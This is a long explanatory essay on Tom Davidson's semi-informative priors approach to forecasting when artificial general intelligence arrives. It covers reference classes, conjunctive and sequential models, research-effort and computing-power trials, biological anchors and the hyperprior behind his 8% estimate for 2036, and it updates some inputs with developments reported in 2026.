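The assumption of a constant chance looks plainly wrong for an invention. No one in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many years they spent on it. Inventors first needed batteries, better vacuum pumps and some understanding of electricity, and as these arrived the chance of success rose from zero to near certainty. Thomas Edison's search for a filament, in which he tested thousands of plant materials, was much more like a series of separate draws, but it was brief and came near the end. On this view, a model that gives AGI the same underlying chance in 1957 as in 2027 misrepresents how research works.

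Epoch AI lists the constant chance among the framework's weaknesses, and Davidson accepts that it is unrealistic. One reply is to choose a later start date. If AGI had no chance in the first ten years, the start date can move to 1966, which raises the central forecast from 2.64% to 2.71%. Davidson admits that this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the real chance would climb gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966.

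Davidson's main reply is a conjunctive model, in which AGI requires success at several tasks instead of one, such as automating driving, teaching and consulting. Each task has its own unknown annual chance of success and its own run of trials. Davidson treats the tasks as independent, so the chance that all of them are complete by a given year is the product of each task's chance of being complete by then. AGI is then very unlikely in the first few years, and its annual chance rises for some decades before it begins to fall.

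Adding tasks makes AGI harder, so to compare fairly with the simple model, Davidson raises the first-trial probability of each task until the overall chance of AGI in the first 100 years matches that model's. In the central case that chance is 25%, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/100 for each of two tasks, 1/60 for each of three, or 1/17 for each of ten.

On this basis the more realistic, conjunctive model makes AGI somewhat more likely in the near future. Davidson's central figure for the years from 2020 to 2036 rises from 4.2% with a single task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. For the ten years from the end of 2026, the figures are 2.6%, 3.4% and 4.5%. Both models must assign the same total probability to the first century, so the conjunctive model's lower probability for the early decades means a higher one for the later decades.

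Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which each step can begin only when the previous one is finished. In this model, the annual chance of AGI stays low for longer and later rises further. With ten steps, it overtakes the simple model's annual chance after about 50 years, and from then on the two are within roughly a factor of two of each other.

### Not knowing how many steps remain

These results assume the forecaster has no idea how much of the work is done. The isolated person knows that at least one requirement is unmet, because AGI does not exist, but doesn't know how many.

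In the two-task case, after 70 years there is a 59% chance that only one task remains and a 41% chance that both do. If one remains, its chance of completion within ten years is 5.6%. If both remain, the chance of completing both is that figure squared, or 0.3%. The weighted average is the 3.4% given above, and almost all of it comes from the case where only one task remains. If the isolated person learned that neither task was complete, the forecast would fall by a factor of about ten.

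Davidson gives a more extreme example. Suppose that at the end of 2020 three independent requirements were still unmet after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability of 1/2, each had only a 20% chance of being met by 2036, so the chance of meeting all three was 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. With four unmet requirements the chance was 0.2%, and with five it was 0.03%. For the ten years from the end of 2026, the chance of meeting three is 0.2%. It falls to 0.04% if each has a first-trial probability of 1/60, which keeps the original chance of AGI in the first century at 25%.

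This is the most promising way for a sceptic to defend a very low forecast without having expected AGI to take a thousand years. But it requires strong assumptions. The forecaster has to know that several requirements are unmet, which the isolated person cannot know without looking at what AI systems can do. The requirements also have to be independent. Davidson points out that if AGI had 1,000 requirements and researchers had met 997 of them, the model would treat the last three as if they were the only ones, even though 997 successes would be excellent evidence that the other three were achievable.

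Researchers may also have worked on a requirement for only a few years, so 64 years of failure may overstate its difficulty. A single advance can also meet several requirements at once, as when one method improves translation, programming and image recognition. A forecaster who expects this should multiply fewer small probabilities. Even with three independent requirements unmet in 2020, Davidson's example gives a 22% chance of AGI by 2120.

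### How much the choice of distribution matters

Davidson's last reply is that the story about trials only serves to produce a probability distribution over how long AGI takes, and a forecaster can adopt that distribution without believing the story. Davidson argues that the results depend on three judgements: how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much failure should change that view, and how fast the inputs to research will grow. Any reasonable distribution that respects these judgements should give a forecast within a factor of two.

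Comparing different assumptions tests this. The table shows the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 under each one. In the middle column, every assumption gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the first 100 years, as in Davidson's central case. In the right-hand column, every assumption instead matches the central case's 63% chance in the first 500 years.

| Assumption about how AGI arrives | Matched on the first 100 years | Matched on the first 500 years |
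|---|---|---|
| Constant annual chance, size unknown (Davidson's central case) | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Constant annual chance, size known | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Two independent requirements | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Annual chance that grows in proportion to the years worked, size unknown | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 independent requirements | 4.5% | 1.9% |

As Davidson says, the forecasts stay within a factor of two of the central case when the assumptions agree about the first century. This is not very surprising, since the ten years being forecast fall inside that century. When the assumptions agree only about the first 500 years, one forecast is less than half the central figure, because a slow start can push much of the probability past 2036.

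A more pessimistic starting point widens the gap. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the simple model gives 0.93%, while a model with 100 requirements and the same chance of success in the first 500 years gives 0.08%. Davidson recognises that assuming many requirements can produce a very low forecast. This assumption amounts to believing that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work was almost certain not to be enough. Davidson thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident in that view but gives it some weight.

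So the distribution hardly matters for a forecaster who has a definite view about the first century of research. Davidson has such a view, since the first-trial probability rests partly on judgements about what serious fields achieve in 50 or 100 years. The distribution matters more for someone whose views concern much longer periods. In most cases, the first-trial probability still has a larger effect than the distribution. Moving it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 multiplies the ten-year forecast by six.

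Davidson does not claim the argument is conclusive, and lists eleven other distributions to try. At least one of them, the Lomax distribution, would change nothing, because Davidson's framework approaches it as the trials get shorter. A log-normal distribution could differ more, particularly a narrow one centred several centuries after 1956. But justifying a narrow distribution requires evidence of roughly how long AGI should take, which the isolated person does not have.

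## Choosing reference classes for human-level AI

The central forecast of 2.6% rests on a first-trial probability of 1/300, which Davidson reached by comparing AGI with four reference classes. Davidson acknowledges that the comparisons are weak. Davidson chose these classes because they yielded usable numbers, and does not think they are the most relevant ones possible.

Each reference class is used to estimate the chance that a certain kind of project succeeds within k years. If the prior has one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, that chance is k/(N − 1 + k), so the estimate determines N. In an example with invented data, Davidson supposes that researchers solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years. Setting 20/(N − 1 + 20) equal to 25% gives N = 61.

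### Technologies that a serious field is trying to build

Davidson puts most weight on ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to develop. "Feasible" means that a large proportion of experts expect success eventually and a reasonable proportion think it could come within decades. Davidson says AGI meets both conditions.

Ideally, someone would list the goals of many such fields and count how many they reached. Davidson had no such data. A supplement to the report, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, instead lists achievements that show how far research can get:

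| Starting point | End point | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong nuclear force unknown (1930) | First nuclear power plant (1951) | 21 |
| Role of DNA unknown (1927) | Relationship between DNA, RNA and proteins understood (1957) | 30 |
| Infections treated mostly with folk remedies (1900) | Most of today's classes of antibiotic on the market (1962) | 62 |
| No sustained powered flight (1900) | Moon landing and jumbo jet (1969) | 69 |
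| First general-purpose digital computer (1945) | Three billion internet users (2015) | 70 |
| Electrons and quanta unknown (1895) | Standard model of particle physics (1970) | 75 |
| Electrification begins in the US and Britain (1880) | Electrification complete (1960) | 80 |
| Lavoisier's definition of an element (1789) | Mendeleev's periodic table (1871) | 82 |
| First solar panel (1881) | Solar panels supply 2.6% of the world's electricity (2017) | 136 |
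| First commercial steam engine (1712) | Steam supplies 80% of US power (1860) | 148 |

The supplement gives an average of 78 years. Davidson's main report counts 11 examples, with a median of 75.

The list fits its reference class only loosely. Nobody was trying to write down the standard model in 1895 or to put three billion people online in 1945. Several of the end points also include the time a technology took to spread. The steam engine already worked in 1712, for example, and the next 148 years cover its adoption. Ending each wait at the first working version would make some much shorter, while starting when someone first wanted the result would make others longer.

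Taken at face value, a median wait of 75 years implies a first-trial probability of 1/76. Davidson reads the list as suggesting something between 1/100 and 1/50, and uses 1/50 as an optimistic estimate. The conservative estimate is 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance in its first century. One reason for the lower estimate is that AGI may be unusually ambitious even by the standards of this list. It may also take the form of thousands of specialised systems, and extending them to every human task could easily take more than 100 years. Researchers may do better when they explore freely than when they pursue a goal fixed in advance. The list also leaves out failures, so Davidson divides the estimate by three.

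This class also gives a lower bound on the probability. Davidson thinks it would be overconfident to give a serious field less than a 3% chance of achieving a central aim in 100 years, or less than a 1% chance in 30. A first-trial probability of 1/3,000 only just meets both conditions. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy sets a higher minimum of a 5% chance in the first 50 years, which requires a first-trial probability of about 1/950. Anyone whose ten-year forecast is below 1% on these grounds has to reject that higher minimum, and is then disagreeing about how often research fields succeed in general.

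### How many failures are missing

Davidson chose the achievements on the list knowing that they had all succeeded. This selection bias makes success look more common than it is. The size of the error depends on how many comparable efforts failed.

Suppose that for every success of the kind on the list, m similar efforts had still not succeeded after 75 years. Half of the successes took 75 years or less, so the chance of success within 75 years is ½ ÷ (1 + m). Setting this equal to 75/(N − 1 + 75) gives

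N − 1 = 75 × (1 + 2m).

| Failed efforts for every success | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/76 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 1/226 | 3.3% |
| 1.5 | 1/301 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 1/976 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 1/3,076 | 0.3% |

Davidson's central estimate therefore implies that three such efforts fail for every two that succeed. The bottom of the preferred range, 1/1,000, implies about six failures per success, and the floor of 1/3,000 implies about 20. Six failures per success does not seem far-fetched for goals as ambitious as AGI. Historians could in principle settle this by counting how often fields reached goals that were as central to them as AGI is to AI, which Davidson suggests as useful future work.

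The supplement has a partial defence. A year counts as a trial only if a serious field sustains its effort, and funders tend to abandon hopeless projects. If AI research has lasted 70 years, it is probably more like the successful projects than a random ambition would be. This has some force, but sustained effort doesn't guarantee success. Physicists have worked on fusion power since about 1950, and most of them think it feasible, but nobody has built a commercial plant. The defence also relies on knowing that the effort lasted, which a forecaster choosing a first-trial probability in 1956 did not know.

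### Two ceilings

Two of Davidson's classes only set an upper limit on the first-trial probability. One consists of the transformative technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020. If the method gives AGI a fair chance because a field is working on it, it must also give the other technologies a fair chance, and the combined forecast should not predict more upheaval than is credible. Davidson supposes that there were ten such technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in a ten-year period, which suggests a first-trial probability below 1/100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 reduces the upper limit to 1/300.

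These ceilings are about right if each of the ten technologies had gone as long without success as AI had by 2020. After 64 failures, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives a chance of 10/(N + 73) over the next ten years. An expected 0.5 arrivals among the ten requires a 5% chance for each, so N is 127. An expected 0.25 arrivals requires a 2.5% chance for each, so N is 327.

This result depends heavily on the choice to list ten technologies. With the same limit of 0.5 arrivals, a list of five would allow a first-trial probability of 1/27, and a list of 20 would allow only 1/327. There is no agreed way to decide whether quantum computing or treatments for ageing belong on the list. Davidson considers this class highly relevant in principle, because a method that makes silly predictions about other technologies should not be trusted on AGI, but he gives very little weight to the exact numbers.

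The other ceiling comes from past developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives a chance of about 1/130 a year, equivalent to two transformations in 260 years of progress at the modern pace. AGI is only one possible cause of the next transformation, so its chance should be lower.

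If the two events are the beginnings of farming and of industry, counting calendar years would give a far lower figure. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, so the rate would be one event every 6,000 years. Weighting by progress is more sensible, as it was for very early start dates. But two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely under either method. If transformations happen at random at a steady rate, observing two in 260 years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1/1,100 to 1/36 a year.

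Davidson finds this class somewhat informative. It quantifies the common objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. Its main weakness is that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's. In that case the true rate could be well below 1/130, though nobody can say how far below.

### Mathematical conjectures

The best data are on mathematical conjectures, the class that Davidson considers least relevant. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) started from conjectures that Wikipedia mentioned in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The researchers then used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that estimates the share of cases lasting beyond each age and can include those still open.

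An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the results closely. This implies an annual chance of a solution of ln(2)/117, or about 1/170. Davidson uses this figure directly as an estimate of the first-trial probability, which gives a 4.0% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036.

An exponential curve implies a constant hazard rate, which fits poorly with the rest of Davidson's model. If conjectures varied greatly in difficulty, mathematicians would solve the easy ones first, and the rest would become less likely to be solved as they aged. AI Impacts found little sign of this. If AGI also had a constant hazard rate, 70 years of failure would not change the estimate, and the chance of AGI within ten years would be 5.7%. But selection may be hiding a decline in the rate for conjectures.

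The direction of the bias is hard to determine. AI Impacts says that the result holds for problems "remembered as a notable conjecture". Conjectures proved within a year seldom become famous as conjectures, so the list probably contains too few quick successes. It also omits problems that mathematicians failed to solve and then forgot. The Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post that people wrongly imagine "a box of conjectures out there" from which mathematicians draw. Mathematicians choose which questions to pose partly by judging which are within reach, and no one has a complete list of those they might have posed.

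### Arriving at a range

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies a serious field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Above 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% | Most informative |
| Transformative technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 5.6%, or 2.6% | Weakly informative |
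| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% | Least informative |

Davidson did not find it useful to combine these with a formula. The bottom of the preferred range is 1/1,000 because Davidson thinks serious fields deserve at least a modest chance of success within a few decades. The top, 1/100, is a loose reading of the two ceilings, one of which is actually 1/130. Davidson also wants to avoid large updates towards AGI being impossible. Davidson leans towards the higher end of the range and gives 1/300, "perhaps higher", as a single best guess.

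A first-trial probability of 1/300 satisfies or nearly satisfies every constraint in the table, which is mildly reassuring, but the constraints are loose enough that many other numbers would too. Davidson thinks people could reasonably differ from each figure by a factor of three or more. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three in each direction gives 1/900 to 1/100, so the width of the range comes about as much from this allowance for error as from the four sets of data.

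### The same project in many classes

An insurer estimating how long a 50-year-old woman will live can look up figures for women of 50, for smokers, or for marathon runners. If she is all three, the figures will disagree. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, discussed this problem in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). Any single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and we cannot tell from the frequencies which class to use. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

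The advice works for insurance because there are millions of 50-year-old women. The narrowest class for AI, attempts to build human-level AI, has one member and no successes. To get any statistics, a forecaster has to widen the class, and each widening brings in cases that are less like AI. In Davidson's table, the class with the best data is the one whose members least resemble AGI.

Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every interpretation of probability that gives real guidance faces some version of the problem. Treating probabilities as degrees of belief, as Davidson does, does not by itself avoid it. A theory that requires only that people's beliefs be consistent does escape, but it doesn't tell them what to believe. Hájek suggested treating conditional probabilities as basic, so that a person has one chance of reaching 80 given that she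 smokes and another given that she runs. This removes the contradiction, but an insurer must still decide which facts to condition on, and so must someone forecasting AI.

The academics who reviewed Davidson's report, including Hájek, suggested several other classes, which Davidson lists without working out the numbers. One is ancient, extremely difficult ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon. Another is the time from the first idea for a technology to its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, or flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Others include hard business problems and the growth of the world economy.

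The economist Robin Hanson had already used economic growth this way in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which divides economic history into hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, and multiplied world output by a few hundred. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new and much faster mode might begin within the next century. Davidson's ceiling of 1/130 comes from much the same two transitions, but Hanson measures the time between them in economic growth.

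Davidson also proposes collecting predictions of new technologies from about 1850 to 1920 that sounded wild at the time, and checking how many came true. This list would include technologies that were never developed, which a list of famous inventions leaves out.

Rough numbers for some of these classes show how much the choice matters:

| Rival class and assumption | First-trial probability | Chance by the end of 2036 |
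|---|---|---|
| New mode of economic growth: even chance within a century of 2000, counting from 2000 | 1/101 | 7.4% |
| Computers: 108 years from Babbage's design of 1837 to 1945, taken as the median wait | 1/109 | 5.3% |
| Wild predictions: suppose one in ten comes true within a century | 1/901 | 1.0% |
| Flight: about 2,300 years from ancient Greece to 1903, taken as the median wait | 1/2,301 | 0.4% |
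| Ancient ambitions: one in six achieved in about 2,000 years | 1/10,001 | 0.1% |

The highest forecast is more than 70 times the lowest. The forecasts based on computers and flight differ by a factor of more than ten, although both come from the same suggested class.

Some of the spread between these forecasts is avoidable. The two lowest count each ancient and medieval year as a full year of research, whereas the earlier weighting by technological progress would count it as a fraction of one. The growth forecast covers any new growth mode, whether or not AI causes it. A class such as "failed technologies" is inadmissible because nobody can know that AGI belongs to it without knowing the outcome. Membership has to depend on facts available before the outcome, such as whether a research field is trying to build the technology.

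Dropping the worst candidates leaves forecasts from about 1% to 7%, not far from Davidson's. But deciding which candidates are worst requires judgement about AI, and a sceptic who thinks AGI is more like immortality than like the computer will not accept the result. Some critics conclude that no number is worth giving. A more modest response is to make the forecast less confident to reflect the disagreement. Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, another reviewer, connected this to the number of virtual successes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally difficult, the forecaster could be confident of the starting estimate and use a high number of virtual successes. If AGI fits several classes loosely, the number should be low. But the choice between 0.5 and 1 hardly changes the central forecast, so this adjustment is small relative to the uncertainty.

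### Would the method expect the philosopher's stone?

If the method gives AGI a probability of a few per cent because people have tried to build it, perhaps it would do the same for anything else people have tried to achieve. Davidson discusses the objection that the framework assigns too much probability to "crazy events", such as the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone, which alchemists believed would turn base metals into gold.

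Davidson replies that the inputs would be different for the philosopher's stone. No serious field is looking for the stone, so its first-trial probability should be lower. The search began long ago, so there have been many more failures. Experts consider AGI possible, while a forecaster should start with a high probability that the stone is impossible. The number of AI researchers and their computing power are also growing quickly, whereas hardly anyone still practises alchemy.

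A numerical example shows which of these differences matters. Suppose alchemists began looking for the philosopher's stone 1,700 years ago, and the first-trial probability is 1/300, as for AGI. After 1,700 failures, the chance of finding it in the next ten years is 10/2,009, or 0.5%, which is still absurdly high. If the forecaster also initially assigns a 90% probability to the stone being impossible, the failures raise that probability to 98.4%, and the ten-year chance falls to about 1 in 12,000.

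So the forecast is sensible because of the chemistry behind the 90% and a lower first-trial probability. Centuries of failure are not enough on their own. The reply succeeds, but it does so by using knowledge about the particular goal, as Turchin did when excluding the EmDrive.

The objection is harder to answer for someone in the past. Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton both practised alchemy, so a forecaster in 1680 who relied on expert opinion might have classed the philosopher's stone as a feasible goal of a serious field. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and about 1,350 years of failure, the forecast for the next decade would have been 0.6%. That forecast was wrong, but not foolish for someone who knew nothing about atomic nuclei.

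The supplement adds that the human brain proves general intelligence can exist, though perhaps only in living things. Alchemists could similarly have pointed out that gold exists. Physicists have since turned other elements into gold, but at a cost far above the metal's value.

### When the base rate moves

A base rate reflects the conditions in which its data were collected. AI Impacts measured how quickly conjectures were resolved up to 2020, when people did almost all the work, and in 2026 those conditions changed within months.

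Early in the year, Scientific American reported that language models had not yet produced a proof that would cause a stir. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April, AI models had solved more than half of the research problems in First Proof, a test set by mathematicians, with varying amounts of human help. An AI system then solved, on its own, "a prominent open problem, central to a subfield of mathematics", according to a description quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model named Astra, including solutions to three more of Paul Erdős's problems (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, said that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

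At a rate of 1/170 a year, a conjecture has a 5.7% chance of being resolved within ten years. If AI multiplied the annual rate by ten, to 1/17, the chance would be 45%, and a forecast based on the old rate would be far too low. The tenfold increase is only an illustration, since no one has repeated the AI Impacts study with the 2026 results. A long historical average would also respond slowly to such a change. After 100 years at 1/170, a single year at ten times that rate raises the average only to about 1/156.

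Even so, 1/170 remains the appropriate first-trial probability for AGI from this class, because that input to Davidson's model describes how hard the problem looked in 1956, when mathematicians worked without AI. The assumption that the underlying chance of success stays the same from year to year is more doubtful. If AI speeds up research generally, including AI research, the waits in Davidson's list of achievements are also too long to guide estimates for the coming decade.

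A forecaster who follows the news can make this correction, unlike the isolated person, who never hears of the proofs. But the forecaster should not then count the same proofs again as evidence of AI progress.

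## Counting research effort and computing power in place of years

Davidson's calendar-year model treats 1960 and 2026 as equally good chances to build AGI, although far more people work on AI now. If the number of researchers has grown by 11% a year, as Davidson assumes, there are now about 1,000 times as many as in 1960. The isolated person knows this, and also how much computing power the researchers use. Davidson therefore reran the model with trials based on research effort, and then on computing power. In 2020, the central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power.

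### Research effort

The simplest change is to count every researcher-year as one trial. Unless the first-trial probability were tiny, recent years would then dominate, and the forecast would approach the 66% that came from sampling evenly over AI papers. Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% rise in total researcher-years so far, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as one trial, as does going from 100,000 to 101,000.

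This definition comes from a model of technological progress by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later work. It is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and negative if the remaining ideas are harder to find.

Davidson adds two assumptions. One is that φ is less than 1. If φ were exactly 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate of technology. In the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate, which suggests a lower value. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^φ and adding up over time then gives, if we ignore progress from before the research began,

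A^(1 − φ) = (1 − φ) × δ × R,

where R is the total number of researcher-years. So A is proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)), and a 1% rise in R always raises A by the same percentage. That percentage is about 2% if φ is ½ and about 0.5% if φ is −1.

The other assumption is that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson admits that this is not trivial, since one could instead assign equal chances to equal absolute rises. The percentage version suits a forecaster who doesn't know even roughly how much work AGI needs. For any given value of the unknown chance, going from 10,000 to 100,000 researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as going from 100,000 to a million.

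If the number of researchers has grown at a constant percentage rate, the years 1960 and 2026 therefore contain the same number of trials, because a workforce 1,000 times larger is adding to a total that is also about 1,000 times larger. The forecast rises only because AI research has grown faster than research in general.

Davidson converts the first-trial probability from years to research effort by requiring that the forecast stay the same if AI research had grown at a typical rate. The typical rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. At that rate, a year contains 4.2 trials, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year becomes about 1/1,270 per trial. At 11% growth, a year contains 10.5 trials, so each year of AI research counts as about 2.5 typical years.

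By the end of 2020, 64 years of AI research counted as about 159 typical years, and the next 16 would count as about 40. The calendar-year formula then gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The same calculation at the end of 2026 gives 25/(299 + 174 + 25), or 5.0%, for the ten years to the end of 2036. Counting each year once gives 2.6%. The chance rises by less than the full factor of 2.5 because faster growth also means that more trials have already failed.

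Davidson's sources suggested that AI research grows by 3% to 21% a year, which gives a 3.2% to 11% probability of AGI by 2036. The 11% comes from the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years. The growth rate assumed for a typical field matters about as much. Some individual fields grew by 8.6% a year, and taking that as typical reduces the central estimate from 8% to 5.1%. A forecaster who chose 1/300 with fast-growing fields in mind has already allowed for some of this growth. Because this risks counting the growth twice, Davidson advises such a forecaster to give the calendar-year result more weight.

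### Computing power

For computing power, a trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred to use the total computation in AI research, but it is harder to measure and forecast. The underlying growth model is the same, except that the rise in this maximum replaces the number of researchers.

Davidson links this to research effort with X, the number of doublings of the computing record that are as likely to produce AGI as one doubling of total researcher-years. An OpenAI study found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that period. Davidson uses X = 5 as the central value. Davidson concedes that this estimate relies on a detail of AI research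 that the isolated person should not know, and describes it as a light anchor.

The count of trials starts with the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020, the price of computation had fallen by a factor of 10^11, and spending on the largest system had risen to the $4.6 million that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was thought to have cost. The computation used for the largest system therefore grew by a factor of nearly 10^18. Starting with $100 instead of $1 would add only about two percentage points to the forecast.

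With X = 5, each tenfold rise in the record counts as about 11 typical years of research. The growth up to 2020 then counts as 193 years of failure, more than the 159 from research effort. Davidson assumed that the price would fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if spending on the largest training run reaches $100 million, and about 13% if it reaches $100 billion.

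These average about 10%, only slightly above the 8% from research effort. Most of the further rise to 15% comes from Davidson's biology-based estimates of how much computation AGI needs.

### The biological anchors

These estimates start from a figure by Joseph Carlsmith, then Davidson's colleague, that about 10^15 operations a second might match the human brain. Davidson derives three hypotheses:

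- **Lifetime learning.** A brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest system uses that much.
- **Evolution.** The nervous systems of all animals in evolutionary history performed about 10^41 operations, on an estimate by another colleague, Ajeya Cotra. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by that point.
- **Brain debugging.** Developers would need to run a brain-sized system for at least two weeks to fix its faults. AGI therefore cannot arrive before the record reaches 10^21 operations.

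The lifetime anchor uses the first hypothesis and starts in 1956. The evolutionary anchor combines the other two, so it starts at 10^21 operations. Evolution needed far more computation than a human lifetime does, but the evolutionary anchor still gives the higher forecast because GPT-3 used only about 300 times that starting amount, so few trials had failed.

A fourth model spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the 20 powers of ten between 10^21 and 10^41 operations, giving each 4%, and puts the rest beyond 10^41. Each tenfold rise that fails to produce AGI makes the next more likely to succeed, because fewer possibilities remain. Davidson thinks this log-uniform model suits people who are confident that AGI will need no more computation than evolution did. The main method handles such end-points badly. If AGI were impossible below 10^20 operations and 90% likely by 10^40, it would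 have to be more than 50% likely by 10^23 under that method.

| Source of the estimate for computing power | $100 million spent by 2036 | $100 billion spent by 2036 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over from research effort | 7% | 13% | about 10% |
| Lifetime anchor | 8.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Evolutionary anchor | 13% | 22% | about 17% |
| Log-uniform model | 15% | 29% | 22% |
| All four, equally weighted | 11% | 20% | 15% |

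The anchors rely on estimates of the computation AGI requires and on comparisons between AI and the brain, both of which Davidson's rules exclude. Davidson says they depart "somewhat from the spirit of the report" and includes them because they give broadly similar answers, but they raise the central estimate by about half. A forecaster who wants a prior to combine later with evidence about AI should use the 10% estimate, which leaves out the anchors, to avoid the risk of counting the biological evidence twice.

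The number of virtual successes and the start date hardly affected the calendar-year estimates, but they matter more here because more trials have failed. Using half a virtual success instead of one lowers the research-effort estimate from 7.9% to 5.8%. Starting in 2000 raises it to about 10%. Davidson takes both possibilities seriously and treats them as roughly cancelling out.

### The hyperprior and the published 8%

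Davidson combines the models with a hyperprior, which gives each prior a weight. The starting weight reflects how plausible the prior seems before counting any failures. The forecaster then multiplies it by the probability that the prior gave to AGI not arriving by 2020, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. This is Bayes' rule applied to whole models. The starting weights must ignore the failures, since the update already penalises models for predicting AGI too early.

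If a forecaster starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 a year and keeps those weights fixed, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 9.5%. If the forecaster updates the weights, the weight on 1/10 falls to about 7% and the forecast falls to 5.4%. Updating the weights has a small effect within Davidson's preferred range.

The mixture also includes the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, which no number of failures counts against. Davidson gives it 10% in the central case, and this weight also covers the possibility that AGI has too many independent parts to build within a century. With an initial 20% on impossibility, the calendar-year forecast for 2036 peaks at about 8% when the first-trial probability is near 1/50, and falls to 5.9% when it is 1/10.

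In the central case, calendar years, research effort and computing power each start with 30% of the weight. Half of computing power's share goes to the evolutionary anchor. The table below approximately reconstructs the calculation, assuming that the other half goes to the estimate carried over from research effort and that spending reaches $1 billion by 2036.

| Model | Starting weight | Probability it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight after 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
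|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32% | 4.2% |
| Research effort | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% |
| Computing power, carried over | 15% | 61% | 12% | 8.8% |
| Computing power, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 17% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The weighted average is 7.3%. Davidson's own table gives 7.5%, which the summary rounds to 8%. The evolutionary anchor accounts for nearly two fifths of the total, although it is the part that most clearly breaks the method's rules. Without it, the same calculation gives about 5.4%.

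Davidson's low and high estimates change several inputs at once:

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on late start dates | none | 15% | 80% |
| Weights on years, research effort and computing power | 50%, 30%, 0% | 30%, 30%, 30% | 10%, 40%, 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
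| Annual growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central probability rises only from 8% by 2036 to 20% by 2100, partly because Davidson assumes that after 2036 growth in research effort drops to 4.3% a year and spending on the largest training run stops rising. The weights come from intuition, as Davidson says, so the range from 1% to 18% reflects different judgements and is not a statistical confidence interval.

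### What has happened to the inputs since 2020

The central case implied that the largest training run would grow about 22,000-fold between 2020 and 2036, to roughly 6.5 × 10^27 operations. This growth averages 1.9-fold a year and amounts to about 1,000 trials.

Growth has been much faster. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. This is roughly 3,100 times the figure for GPT-3, so about 810 of the 1,000 trials assumed for 16 years took place in the first six years. The estimate also exceeds the 6.5 × 10^26 operations that Davidson's conservative case, with spending of $100 million, assumed for 2036.

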